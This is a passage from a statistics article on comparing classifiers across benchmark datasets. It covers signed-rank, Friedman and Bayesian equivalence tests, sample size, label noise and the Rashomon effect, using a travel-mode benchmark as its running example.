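The p-value of 0.02 is probably too favourable to gradient boosting. Three of the five datasets come from one American survey, so they are not independent. Averaging those three into one leaves a mean gap of 5.4 points over three surveys, with t about 3.5 and p about 0.07. The p-value also needs some correction because gradient boosting was chosen after the results were known. The benchmark has 102 models that are not discrete choice models, and a strict correction for the freedom to pick any of them would require a p-value below 0.05/102, or about 0.0005. That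 threshold is too strict, because many of the 102 are close variants of each other and gradient boosting is popular enough that someone could have named it in advance.

The result also applies only to these two models, not to related ones. The benchmark includes SimpleLogistic, a machine learning version of logistic regression that is similar in form to the multinomial logit. It scored 50.01% on American travel modes, 73.50% in London, 58.02% on trip purpose and 63.15% on car ownership, within 1.3 points of gradient boosting each time. Most of the gap between gradient boosting and the multinomial logit on those datasets is therefore a gap between two kinds of logistic regression. The multinomial logit may have done badly because of how its utilities were set up or estimated.

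### The signed-rank test for two models

Demšar advises against the paired t-test for most comparisons over datasets, for three reasons. First, as described earlier, a point of accuracy may not mean the same on every dataset. Second, with fewer than about 30 datasets, the test needs normally distributed differences, but there are too few differences to check whether they are normal. Third, the test is sensitive to outliers such as the car ownership result.

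Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test instead. It has four steps:

1. Subtract one model's score from the other's on each dataset.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs, so that the smallest gets rank 1. Equal differences share the average of their ranks.
3. Add up the ranks of the datasets on which the first model won, and separately those on which the second won. Split the ranks of exact ties evenly between the two sums.
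4. Take the smaller sum, T, and look up whether it is small enough for the number of datasets.

Demšar applies this to the decision-tree program from the first section, with and without a tuned setting, on 14 datasets. The largest gain, 0.063 on a dataset about lymph disease, gets rank 14. The ranks add up to 93 for the tuned version and 12 for the untuned one. With 14 datasets, T must be 21 or less for significance at the 5% level, so tuning made a significant difference. A paired t-test on the same scores agrees (p about 0.014). With more than about 25 datasets, an analyst can use a bell-curve approximation:

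z = (T − M(M+1)/4) / √(M(M+1)(2M+1)/24)

The result is significant at the 5% level if z is below −1.96.

The signed-rank test assumes that, if neither model has an advantage, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. With M datasets there are 2ᴹ equally likely patterns of signs, and only two give all the wins to one model. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/2ᴹ. With five datasets it is 2/32 = 0.0625, so gradient boosting could have led by 50 points on every travel dataset without reaching the 5% level. With six datasets the minimum drops to 0.031. The t-test can go below these minimums only because it assumes the differences are normally distributed.

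The sign test is simpler and only counts wins. It doesn't assume that differences on separate datasets are comparable, but it has the same lower limit and is much weaker. Its published thresholds can also be too loose. Demšar's table counts five wins out of five as significant at the 5% level, although the exact two-sided p-value is 0.0625. By the same table, the tuned decision tree is significantly better with 11 wins out of 14, counting one of the two ties as a win, but the exact p-value is 0.057.

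Demšar argues against counting only the wins that are significant on their own dataset, which some researchers do because the others could be luck. In Demšar's thought experiment, one algorithm beats another on all of 1,000 datasets, but never significantly. Chance could hardly explain all 1,000 wins, even though it could explain any one of them. Counting only significant wins would discard this overwhelming evidence.

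To see how the tests behave on real results, Demšar drew 1,000 random sets of ten datasets from a collection of 40 and compared pairs of algorithms on each set. The signed-rank test almost always gave lower p-values than the t-test. In theory the t-test should detect more real differences when the paired differences are normally distributed, so Demšar takes this result as a sign that they often aren't. But nobody knew which pairs of algorithms truly differed, so the lower p-values don't show that the signed-rank test was right more often.

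### The Friedman test for several models

Testing every pair among many algorithms produces false alarms. Seven algorithms form 21 pairs, and at the 5% level about one of them will look different by chance even if all seven algorithms are equally good. Demšar therefore recommends starting with the Friedman test, which checks whether the algorithms differ at all.

The analyst ranks the k models on each of the M datasets, with 1 for the best, and averages each model's ranks to get its mean rank Rⱼ. If all the models were equally good, every mean rank would be close to (k+1)/2. The test statistic grows as the mean ranks move away from that value:

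χ² = 12M / (k(k+1)) × [Σⱼ Rⱼ² − k(k+1)²/4]

Because this version detects too few differences, Demšar prefers a corrected one:

F = (M − 1)χ² / (M(k − 1) − χ²)

Demšar's example adds two more versions of the decision-tree program. One has a second setting tuned and the other has both settings tuned.

| Version | Mean rank on 14 datasets |
|---|---|
| Untuned | 3.143 |
| First setting tuned | 2.000 |
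| Second setting tuned | 2.893 |
| Both tuned | 1.964 |

Here χ² is 9.28 and F is 3.69, above the threshold of 2.85, so the versions are not all equally good. To find out which ones differ, the analyst can run the Nemenyi test, which compares every pair. Two models differ significantly if their mean ranks are at least this far apart:

CD = q √(k(k+1) / (6M)) = 2.569 × √(20/84) ≈ 1.25

The constant q comes from a table and adjusts for the number of pairs compared. The largest difference in the example is 3.143 − 1.964 = 1.179, so no pair differs significantly under the Nemenyi test, even though the Friedman test found some difference.

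A researcher who planned only to compare the untuned version with the three others has three tests to correct for instead of six. Demšar applies Holm's procedure, which orders the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.05/3 (0.017), 0.05/2 (0.025) and 0.05, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. The p-values are 0.016, 0.019 and 0.607, so tuning the first setting and tuning both are now significant improvements. The conclusion from the same data therefore depends on which comparisons the researcher committed to beforehand.

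### Objections to the tests

Critics of the Friedman test complain that it discards information. If three models score 80.4%, 80.3% and 70.0% on a dataset, they get ranks 1, 2 and 3, as if the two gaps were equal. With only two models, the ranks show only which one scored higher, so the test extends the weak sign test rather than the signed-rank test. The result for two models can also depend on which others are in the comparison. In Demšar's example, tuning the first setting is a significant improvement when the signed-rank test compares only the versions with and without that tuning, but not when the Nemenyi test compares all four versions.

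Demšar defends ranks on the grounds that the usual alternative, analysis of variance, assumes normal scores and a uniform pattern of variation across models, and benchmark results probably violate these assumptions. The choice between them may not matter much. When Milton Friedman compared his rank test with analysis of variance on 56 problems in 1940, the two agreed at the 5% level on 50. An analyst with a few planned comparisons can also skip the overall test, run the signed-rank test on each pair and apply Holm's correction. This keeps more of the information and stops irrelevant models from affecting the ranks.

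A broader objection applies to significance testing itself, because a p-value combines the size of a gap with how precisely it was measured. Results in Boulesteix, Hable and colleagues (2013), *A Statistical Framework for Hypothesis Testing in Real Data Comparison Studies*, illustrate this. The team predicted a binary outcome from gene activity on 50 datasets, using one simple classification method with either all the genes or only the 500, 20 or 10 most promising ones.

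| More accurate version | Compared with | Mean gap, in points | Spread of differences | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 genes | All genes | 3.8 | 6 | 0.00005 |
| 10 genes | All genes | 3.6 | 10 | 0.009 |
| 20 genes | 10 genes | 0.9 | 2 | 0.0002 |

The 0.9-point gap has a much smaller p-value than the 3.6-point gap because it varied less across datasets. Ranking these findings by p-value would put a minor improvement ahead of one four times its size.

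A p-value also depends on when the researcher planned to stop. Suppose a model wins on six datasets and then loses on a seventh. If the plan was to use seven datasets, the one-sided p-value is the probability of at least six wins in seven, or 8/128 ≈ 0.06. If the plan was to stop at the first loss, the p-value is the probability of six wins in a row, or 1/64 ≈ 0.016. The same results are therefore significant at the 0.05 level only under the second plan. A researcher can prevent this ambiguity by fixing the number of datasets in advance.

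Critics prefer an estimate of the gap with confidence intervals at many levels. For gradient boosting and the multinomial logit, the 50% interval runs from 5.2 to 7.8 points, the 95% interval from 1.6 to 11.4 and the 99% interval from −1.6 to 14.7. Unlike the p-value of 0.02 alone, these intervals show that a true gap of 13 points fits the data about as badly as a gap of zero.

The most serious objection is that no population of datasets exists. A typical benchmark may contain records of blood donors next to chess endgames, and nobody drew them at random. Without a population, a p-value calculated over datasets has no clear meaning, but neither does a confidence interval. Critics can avoid the problem by giving a separate interval for each dataset, though a user can't learn from those intervals how the models will compare on a new dataset.

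### Datasets as the units of a study

Boulesteix and colleagues reply by defining the population. In their report, which also has a 2015 journal version, they take up a question the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich posed in 1998: given results from several domains, which of two algorithms will be more accurate when trained on examples from new domains? Dietterich called it "perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning".

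In their framework, a researcher first names an area of application, such as the diagnosis of cancer from gene activity. Each dataset is a random draw from that area, and the draw determines both the dataset's size and the unknown process that generated its examples. They test the hypothesis that the new method's expected error, averaged over the whole area, is no lower than the old method's. Each dataset contributes one difference, just as each patient contributes one outcome to a clinical trial.

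Boulesteix and colleagues admit that researchers rarely draw datasets at random and often take them from a favourite database. Researchers can use their framework to work out what a sample has to represent, but it doesn't make a poor sample representative. The five travel datasets could plausibly represent surveys of everyday travel, but it is harder to name an area that includes datasets on both blood donors and chess endgames.

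### How many datasets a comparison needs

With a 5% two-sided test and 80% power (the chance of detecting a real gap), Couronné and colleagues' formula for paired comparisons comes to M ≈ 7.85 σ²/δ². If each model runs on datasets of its own, with accuracies that have a standard deviation s, each model needs

M ≈ 2 × 7.85 s²/δ²

A paired study needs about 7.85 × 16/9 ≈ 14 datasets to detect a gap of 3 points when the differences have a standard deviation of 4 points, close to the value for the five travel datasets. An unpaired study needs about 2 × 7.85 × 81/9 ≈ 141 datasets for each model, or 282 in all, to detect the same gap when accuracies have a standard deviation of 9 points.

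Fourteen datasets is slightly too few, because the formula treats σ as known when it has to be estimated. Boulesteix and colleagues allow for this by using quantiles of the t distribution instead of the normal distribution. In a two-sided test, this raises the requirement to about 16 datasets.

A bigger problem is that a small pilot study estimates σ only roughly. If the differences are normally distributed, a standard deviation of 3.95 points from five datasets is compatible with a true value from about 2.4 to 11.4. The number of datasets needed to detect a 3-point difference then ranges from 5 to more than 110. A researcher who plans a benchmark from so few results should allow for a much larger standard deviation than the one observed.

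Published comparisons are often too small by this standard. Boulesteix and colleagues examined three comparisons of classification methods for gene activity data, with six, seven and eleven datasets, and found that the spread of differences varied a lot between pairs of methods. With ten datasets and a spread of 7.5 points, a one-sided test has only about a 60% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points. They concluded that comparisons with the usual five to ten datasets are substantially underpowered. A non-significant result from such a study is weak evidence that two models are equally good.

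### Why more folds do not replace more datasets

Demšar states explicitly that the sample size in these tests is the number of datasets. Five-fold cross-validation on five datasets gives 25 differences, and repeating it ten times gives 250, but the sample size is still five. The folds only help to measure each dataset's difference more accurately.

Boulesteix and colleagues split the variance of the differences into two parts:

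σ² = σ²(between datasets) + σ²(within datasets)

The between-dataset part of the variance in the paired differences reflects true variation in the models' relative accuracy. The within-dataset part is error from estimating each difference on a limited number of examples. More folds or repetitions can reduce only the within-dataset part, while more datasets reduce the contribution of both parts to the standard error.

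Suppose the standard deviation of the gap is 3.5 points between datasets and 2 points within them. With five datasets, the standard error of the mean gap is √((12.25 + 4)/5) ≈ 1.80 points. Measuring the gap perfectly on each dataset would reduce the standard error to √(12.25/5) ≈ 1.57. Doubling the number of datasets without measuring any better would reduce it to √(16.25/10) ≈ 1.27.

Counting folds as if they were datasets can greatly overstate the evidence. Copying each of the five travel differences five times adds no information, but a t-test on the resulting 25 numbers gives t ≈ 9 instead of 3.7, and the p-value falls below one in a million. Differences from real folds are not exact copies, but they are similar because the folds share a dataset and most of their training examples. Counting each sample size separately causes the same problem, since the travel benchmark has 14 combinations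 of dataset and sample size but only five datasets.

Even within one dataset, repetition has limited value. Nadeau and Bengio proposed a correction for overlapping training data that multiplies the variance of the differences by

1/(number of test folds in total) + (test examples / training examples)

where an ordinary t-test would use only the first term. In five-fold cross-validation the second term is 1/4, however often the researcher repeats the procedure. Ten repetitions lower the sum from 0.45 to 0.27, so the standard error falls by about 23%. A test that treated all 50 folds as independent would make it fall by 68%.

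### What a significant gap says about the next dataset

Boulesteix and colleagues distinguish between a researcher who studies methods and a biologist who has collected one dataset. The researcher wants to know which method is better on average over an area, while the biologist wants to know which of two fitted models will make fewer errors on future cases of the same kind. A significant mean difference across datasets doesn't show which model that is.

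For a single new dataset, the spread of differences matters in full, without being divided by √M. If the differences are normally distributed, a 95% prediction interval for the next one is

mean gap ± t* × s_d × √(1 + 1/M)

where t* is the usual threshold for M − 1 degrees of freedom. For gradient boosting and the multinomial logit, this gives 6.5 ± 12.0 points, or from −5.5 to 18.5. The mean gap is significantly above zero in the paired t-test, and gradient boosting won on all five datasets, but the logit could still win on a sixth. Much of that width comes from the car ownership result and from having only five datasets to estimate the spread.

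Even a very large study doesn't remove the uncertainty about the next dataset. With 243 datasets, the lead of random forests over logistic regression is nearly seven standard errors from zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation for it. Yet random forests were ahead on only 69% of the datasets. If the differences followed a bell curve with the same mean and spread, that figure would be 67%. If Couronné and colleagues had used ten times as many datasets, the standard error would have dropped from 0.43 to about 0.14 points and the p-value would have been far smaller, but logistic regression would still have done at least as well on roughly three datasets in ten.

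## How predictable each dataset is, and when a gap is too small to matter

Chance doesn't plausibly explain the 2.9-point lead of random forests over logistic regression, but the lead could still be too small to matter. Whether it matters depends on how far apart two models' accuracies could be on the same data, and on how useful an extra correct prediction is.

### The floor and the ceiling

The base rate is the accuracy reached by always predicting the most common outcome. It serves as a floor, because a model below it would do better by ignoring its inputs. The ceiling is the highest accuracy that any model could reach from the inputs given. For a case with inputs x, the best guess is the most common outcome among all cases with those inputs, so

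base rate = maxₖ P(y = k)

ceiling = average over x of maxₖ P(y = k | x)

where y is the outcome and k runs over its possible values. One minus the ceiling is the lowest error any model could have, which statisticians call the Bayes error.

Suppose half of a city's commuters live near a station and 40% of them drive, while 90% of the others drive. Overall 65% drive, which is the base rate. The best rule predicts the train for people near a station and the car for everyone else. It is right for 60% of the first group and 90% of the second, or 75% in all. No model that knows only where people live can beat 75%, however flexible it is. Two models that both reach the base rate can therefore differ by at most 10 points:

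gap ≤ ceiling − base rate

A new input, such as whether parking at work is free, could raise the ceiling.

The base rate is easy to calculate, but the ceiling, the highest accuracy any model could reach from the same inputs, is usually unknown. It depends on how often people with the same inputs make different choices, and most datasets contain only one case for each combination of inputs. If the only 34-year-old with a certain income and commute drove to work, the data don't show whether 55% or 95% of such people drive. The best accuracy so far is a lower limit for the ceiling, unless it came from luck or leakage. If no model gets above 55%, the ceiling may be 56%, or it may be much higher because of a pattern that none of the models captured.

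### Three travel surveys

The most common way to travel accounts for almost the same share of trips in all three surveys in Wang and colleagues' data. The lift in this table is a model's accuracy minus the base rate, in percentage points.

| | Base rate | Gradient boosting | Multinomial logit | Boosting's lift | Logit's lift | Logit's lift as a share of boosting's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 45.3% | 51.3% | 46.6% | 6.0 | 1.3 | 21% |
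| London | 44.1% | 74.3% | 69.2% | 30.2 | 25.1 | 83% |
| Singapore | 44.7% | 55.5% | 52.6% | 10.8 | 7.9 | 73% |

Boosting leads the logit by similar margins in the United States (4.7 points) and London (5.1), but the American lead is a much larger share of boosting's lift over a rule that ignores every input. In London both models predict far better than that rule, and a planner who keeps the logit loses about a sixth of the lift. In the American data the logit barely beats the rule, and a planner who keeps it loses almost four fifths of the lift.

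The largest share in a dataset doesn't determine how accurately models can predict it. Wang and colleagues expected accuracy on the American data to be only modestly above 45.3% because that was the largest share, but the largest share in the London data is slightly lower and accuracy there is far higher. The inputs may partly explain the difference. The London data include the time and cost of each way of travelling, while the American survey mainly describes people, households and their trips. But the Singapore data also include times and costs, and accuracy there is much closer to the American level.

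How predictable a dataset is also depends on how researchers define the outcome. The team merged 21 American travel modes into six but kept cars and SUVs apart so that no single mode would dominate. Cars, SUVs, vans and trucks account for more than 80% of the trips, so putting them in one category would have raised the base rate above 80% and left less than 20 points for any gap between models. Some of the errors in the six-mode version must come from confusing cars with SUVs, which hardly matters for planning bus routes.

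### Rescaling accuracy

A common way to allow for the base rate is to rescale accuracy:

score = (accuracy − base rate) / (1 − base rate)

The score is 0 for accuracy at the base rate and 1 for perfect prediction. Boosting scores 0.11 and the logit 0.02 in the United States, 0.54 and 0.45 in London, and 0.20 and 0.14 in Singapore. By this score, London is clearly the most predictable of the three. But the gap between the two models is about 0.09 in both the United States and London, because their base rates are so similar, so the score doesn't distinguish those two gaps.

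The ratio of the lifts does separate them, but it is unstable when one lift is small. Boosting's lift in the American data is nearly five times the logit's. If the base rate were 46.3% instead of 45.3%, the lifts would be 5.0 and 0.3 points, and the ratio would be about 18. The mixed logit, which the team could train only on the sample of 1,000 trips, had an accuracy of 42.5%. This is below the base rate, so its lift is negative and a ratio makes no sense.

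When the base rate is high, a small change in accuracy changes the rescaled score a lot. *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets* (Wainer, 2016) uses a dataset on ozone levels in which about 97% of cases have the same outcome. One percentage point of accuracy changes the rescaled score by 0.33 on that dataset, but by only 0.02 on a chess dataset from the same collection with a base rate of about 52%. Averaging the rescaled scores would therefore give a point of accuracy on the ozone data about 16 times the weight of a point on the chess data.

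The formula also uses 100% as the highest achievable accuracy. If the true maximum were 80% in London and 57% in Singapore, boosting would have achieved 84% of the possible lift in London and 88% in Singapore, even though its scores are 0.54 and 0.20. A low score can mean that the model is poor or that the outcome is unpredictable, and you can't tell which from the score alone.

### Noise and near-equal models

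Errors in the recorded outcomes, known as label noise, lower the ceiling and shrink the gaps between models. Suppose there are two possible outcomes and each record is wrong with probability ρ, regardless of the inputs. Then

measured accuracy = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × true accuracy

and every gap shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ρ. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, cite estimates of label noise in real datasets from 8.0% to 38.5%. If noise at those levels behaved as in the formula, a true gap of 5 points would appear as 4.2 points or as 1.2.

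A smaller gap is harder to detect. When two models disagree about a case with two possible outcomes, exactly one of them matches the record, whether or not the record is right. Errors in the records therefore leave the number of disagreements the same while they shrink the gap. If a share ρ of the records is wrong, a test needs 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many cases, which is 2.8 times as many when ρ is 20%.

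Noise also helps explain why very different models often reach nearly the same accuracy. Leo Breiman, who developed random forests, called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given kind whose error is within a small margin of the best model's, such as one percentage point. The Rashomon ratio is the set's share of all models of that kind.

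Semenova and colleagues argue that noise leads to a high Rashomon ratio through the choices analysts make. The ratio is the share of models in a set that are close to the best. Noise makes training results vary more from sample to sample, so complex models do worse on new data than on their training data. An analyst who notices this in cross-validation switches to a simpler set of models, which has a higher ratio. When the researchers added noise to four real datasets, cross-validation selected shallower decision trees. They also found that simpler sets of models had higher ratios on 19 datasets.

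A high Rashomon ratio makes it likely that a simple model can match a complex one. If 1% of a large collection of models are near-best, a random sample of 460 has about a 99% chance of including at least one of them. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves results of this type, although it notes that simple models are not really a random sample of complex ones. In its experiments on 38 datasets, five different algorithms had similar accuracies, within about 5%, when the ratio was high. Similar accuracies did not always mean that the ratio was high. A 5% margin is wider than most of the leads that researchers dispute, so one algorithm could still have a three-point advantage on a dataset with a high ratio.

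Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, separates noisy problems from those in which the inputs determine the outcome. Two patients with the same records may have different outcomes, whereas a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Complex models have transformed image recognition, but Rudin argues that simple models usually do about as well on noisy tabular data. In a project that began in 2007, Rudin's team predicted fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using records going back to the 1880s. Boosting and support vector machines gave no improvement over logistic regression. Logistic regression was also more practical because power engineers could understand it and point out faults in the data.

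Rudin doesn't claim that straight-line models are always enough. The risk of reoffending, for example, falls with age and then levels off, so a model needs a curve to describe it. Random forests can therefore lead logistic regression by 2.9 points without contradicting the theory. But Rudin goes too far in writing that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems "because they can't". Foundation models now lead the main benchmark for tables, and two of them beat a standard logit by about 14 points on the Swissmetro survey. The theory gives reasons to expect that a good simple model exists for noisy data, but it doesn't imply that the model families in a benchmark have produced one.

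### Scoring datasets like exam questions

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of students from the same set of answers. Cardoso, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation*, applied it to 60 datasets from a benchmark called OpenML-CC18, treating each test case as a question and each model as a student. The probability that model j classifies case i correctly is

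Pᵢⱼ = cᵢ + (1 − cᵢ) / (1 + exp(−aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ)))

Here θⱼ is the model's ability and bᵢ is the case's difficulty. The discrimination aᵢ measures how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability, and cᵢ is the chance that a weak model guesses right.

Only ten of the 60 datasets had an average difficulty above zero, and only two were above one. Five of these ten had negative average discrimination, while none of the other 50 did. Negative discrimination means that more capable models are more likely to be wrong. In an exam this usually indicates a faulty question, and in a dataset it may indicate noise or unusual cases. On one of the five, a liver disease dataset, an artificial model that got every case wrong scored higher than one that got every case right. Removing the cases with negative discrimination made the ranking sensible again. An average accuracy that gives such datasets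 full weight may therefore favor weaker models.

The difficulty estimates depend on which models were tested. Cardoso and colleagues used 139 models, of which 120 were neural networks with between one and 120 layers. Very deep networks can fail to train on small tables, so some cases may be hard only for them. The estimates also don't show the highest accuracy that any model could reach. A case can be hard because its outcome is random or because these models missed a pattern, and a dataset in which 95% of cases share an outcome looks easy even if nobody can predict the remaining 5%.

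### A region of practical equivalence

A researcher who has some idea of how large a gap could be still has to decide how large it must be to matter. Significance tests don't help with this. In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016) argue that two models never have exactly the same accuracy, so enough data will make any gap significant. They recommend first setting a region of practical equivalence, the range of gaps too small to matter, and suggest one point of accuracy in either direction. A Bayesian analysis then combines a starting assumption about the gap with the data to estimate the probability that model A is better by more than a point, that model B is, and that the two are practically equivalent.

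For a single dataset, the analysis applies Nadeau and Bengio's correction for overlapping training data to the cross-validation differences. With a neutral starting assumption, its numbers match those of the corrected t-test and differ only in how they are interpreted.

The team's main example compares naive Bayes, which assumes that inputs are unrelated once the outcome is known, with a refinement called AODE that relaxes this assumption. On a dataset about squash, AODE's accuracy was 5.6 points higher, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.30). The Bayesian analysis gives a 79% probability that AODE is better by more than a point, 9% that the two are equivalent and 13% that naive Bayes is better. Someone choosing between the two could act on these probabilities, but might ignore the difference if they saw only the p-value.

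Benavoli and colleagues also show how to turn the probabilities into a decision. If a wrong conclusion is 20 times as bad as reaching none, a researcher should draw a conclusion only when its probability exceeds 95%. They applied this rule to ten pairs of models on 54 datasets, or 540 comparisons. Of the 341 comparisons without a significant difference, 74 showed practical equivalence and the rest were undecided. Of the 199 with a significant difference, 142 showed a practical difference, six showed equivalence and 51 were undecided.

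To draw conclusions across many datasets, the team offers a Bayesian version of the signed-rank test. It gives the probability that each of the three results is the most likely one on a new dataset.

| First model | Second model | p-value | First better | Equivalent | Second better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | AODE | below 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| J48 tree | Grafted J48 tree | below 0.001 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
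| AODE | Hidden naive Bayes | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Naive Bayes | J48 tree | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.77 |

The difference between the two J48 trees is statistically significant but too small to matter. The last two rows both have high p-values, but AODE and hidden naive Bayes are almost certainly equivalent, while naive Bayes and the J48 tree are almost certainly not equivalent.

These probabilities depend strongly on the method, as the first row shows. AODE is better than naive Bayes by more than a point on 24 datasets and worse by more than a point on three. On the other 27, half of the total, the two are within a point of each other. AODE's mean lead is 1.9 points, but its median lead is 0.7. The signed-rank version averages the differences from pairs of datasets, so AODE's largest wins, of up to 17 points, count heavily. A simpler version in the same paper uses only the three counts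 and, with the team's settings, gives a probability of about 0.69 that equivalence is the most likely result. A third version models the uncertainty within each dataset and gives AODE 0.72 and equivalence 0.28. The team prefers this last version because it uses the most information.

Applying the same approach to the five travel datasets, with a neutral starting assumption and normally distributed differences, gives a probability of about 98% that gradient boosting's average lead over the multinomial logit exceeds one point. For a single new dataset, the probabilities are about 86% that boosting is better by more than a point, 6% that the two are equivalent and 8% that the logit is better. These probabilities are probably too favourable to boosting, because three of the five datasets come from one survey.

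### Wainer's threshold of irrelevance

Wainer tried to derive a threshold from data instead of using the conventional one point. The study compared 14 model families on 115 of the 121 datasets from the 2014 comparison by Fernández-Delgado and colleagues, leaving out six with fewer than 100 examples. It merged outcomes so that every task had only two.

Wainer cut each dataset in half, tuned and trained each model on one half, measured its error on the other, and then swapped the halves. The two error rates of a good model differed by a median of 1.12 percentage points. The median difference between the cross-validation error and the error on new data was 1.34 points. Wainer used the smaller figure as the threshold below which a gap doesn't matter, reasoning that a new sample could easily erase such a small gain.

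Random forests had the best mean rank, followed by support vector machines with a curved boundary and then gradient boosting, but the differences among the three were not significant. The table gives the probabilities that their average error rates differ by less than the threshold, and by less than half of it.

| Pair | Within 1.12 points | Within 0.56 points |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest and support vector machine | 0.83 | 0.51 |
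| Random forest and gradient boosting | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Support vector machine and gradient boosting | 0.64 | 0.33 |

None of these probabilities reaches the 95% that Benavoli and colleagues require, so the results suggest equivalence but do not establish it. A version of the model that allows for more outliers gave probabilities of 1.00 for all three at the larger threshold. It also raised the probability that a random forest and a simple neural network are equivalent from 0.08 to 0.64. Wainer preferred the more cautious version, but these large changes show that the answer depends heavily on the statistical model.

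A more basic problem is that the threshold largely reflects the size of the test sets. In the median dataset, each half has 349 examples, so the error rates of a model that is wrong 10% of the time would differ between halves by a median of about 1.5 points by chance alone. The threshold would be far lower in a benchmark of large datasets, although an extra correct prediction would matter just as much. Much of the variation between halves also affects all models together, so a model with a one-point lead may keep it on both halves.

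Wainer also assumes that no family is particularly suited to any dataset, so even strong evidence of equivalence would apply only to average accuracy across datasets.

### Hand's argument about real conditions

The best-known case against chasing small gains is the statistician David Hand's 2006 paper *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*. Hand argued that simple methods usually capture most of the improvement available over the base rate, and that problems outside the benchmark can outweigh whatever a complex method adds. Populations change between training and use, and the training sample may differ from the people the model will serve. Labels contain errors, and definitions can be arbitrary, as when a lender decides how many missed payments make a bad customer. Any of these problems can erase the advantage a model gained by fitting fine details of the original data.

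In one of the replies printed with the article, Jerome Friedman, who developed gradient boosting, agreed that new methods attract too much enthusiasm and that users often assume benefits without checking. Rudin later recalled that papers in the field reported tiny improvements, some of which probably came from uneven data preparation or repeated runs, and that even the genuine ones were too small to be worth implementing.

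The travel data support Hand's first claim. The logit achieves most of boosting's lift in London and Singapore. In the United States it achieves only 21% of it, but another simple method, the machine learning version of logistic regression, reaches 50.0% accuracy, a lift of 4.7 points compared with boosting's 6.0.

Evidence on changing conditions is mixed. In Hillel's London analysis, boosted trees' lead over logistic regression shrank only from about two points to about one and a half on data from a later year of the survey. But a new rail line or a pandemic would be a harder test than the passing of a year. Current foundation models also do relatively worse on some tasks when the test cases come from a later period. Hand's argument is therefore a good reason to test a small lead on later data, but it does not show that small leads always disappear.

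### When one point matters

A threshold for practical equivalence should come from the costs of the decision. Suppose a model makes N predictions a year, each extra correct one is worth v, and switching to a better model costs C a year. The switch pays if the gap exceeds

δ* = C / (N v)

If switching costs $50,000 a year and each correct prediction is worth $5, an organisation with a million cases a year breaks even at an accuracy gap of one percentage point. With ten million cases, it breaks even at a tenth of a point. With 10,000 cases, switching even to a perfect model would lose money if the old one did better than guessing.

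One point can also matter a great deal when accuracy is already close to 100%. A rise from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors, and also halves the work if a person has to check each error by hand. The formula gives this rise the same weight as any other one-point rise because it counts every correct prediction equally. In practice, some errors are often much more serious than others. Missing a tumour, for example, is usually far worse than sending a healthy patient for a second scan. A model with slightly lower accuracy can then be the better choice if it makes fewer of the serious errors.

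## What a family's score stands for: average, best or tuned member

A planner who knows what an extra point of accuracy is worth also needs to know which models differ by that point. "Neural networks beat discrete choice models" can refer to typical members of the two families, the strongest members, or the members users would get after tuning on their own data. The same results can support one of these claims and contradict another.

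### Three claims about a family

Suppose family F has n members, a benchmark has M datasets, and Yᵢⱼ is the accuracy of member i on dataset j. The family's score could be any of these:

- **Average member:** (1/nM) Σᵢ Σⱼ Yᵢⱼ
- **Best member:** the largest value of (1/M) Σⱼ Yᵢⱼ among the members i
- **Tuned member:** (1/M) Σⱼ Yₛ₍ⱼ₎ⱼ, where s(j) is the member that a user would pick for dataset j by cross-validation on the training data

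The average member's score is what someone would expect from picking a member at random, which few people do. In the published version of the travel benchmark, Wang and colleagues note that modellers often compare the best models of each family instead. The best member's score suits someone who always uses one version with a good record. The tuned member's score suits someone who tries several versions on each new dataset. It can be higher than the best single member's score because different versions suit different datasets. It can also be lower if cross-validation on a small dataset leads to a poor choice.

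### Average and best members in the travel study

In the travel benchmark, which family leads depends on whether a family's score stands for its average, best or tuned member. The table gives accuracies over all 14 contexts. The benchmark paper does not report every member's average, so some figures here are calculated from its results by dataset and sample size.

| Family | Members | Average accuracy | Best member | Its accuracy |
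|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 15 | 57.8% | A network with one hidden layer | at most 59.7% |
| Boosting | 23 | 57.0% | Gradient boosting | 61.3% |
| Generalised linear models | 10 | 55.3% | SimpleLogistic | 60.0% |
| Discrete choice models | 3 | 54.4% | Nested logit | 55.0% |

The table skips LogitBoost, which averaged 64.7%, because of doubt about how it counted ties. Even without it, the best boosting model beats the best neural network by at least 1.6 points, although neural networks are 0.8 points better on average. Generalised linear models, which include several kinds of logistic regression, average 2.5 points below neural networks, but their best member is slightly ahead of the best network.

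The study can't settle the claim about tuned members, because Wang and colleagues did not try to tune each model carefully. As a rough substitute, picking the best network at each sample size with hindsight gives about 60.1%. That is still below gradient boosting's 61.3%, but proper tuning could have improved both.

The averages also depend on which models are in each family. Eighteen of the 23 boosting models are boosted neural networks, which did no better than single networks, so the boosting average is a poor guide to the accuracy of boosted trees. Both random forest models have only ten trees, though users commonly train hundreds. The team fixed the nested logit's groups in advance, and let only the constants vary from person to person in the mixed logit.

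A family's score also depends on which models are counted in it. Wang and colleagues point out that discrete choice models can be classed as generalised linear models. They suspect that discrete choice models did worse mainly because standard software for them lacks regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps a model from fitting chance patterns. If they had counted SimpleLogistic as a discrete choice model, that family's best member would have matched the best network.

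### Missing runs

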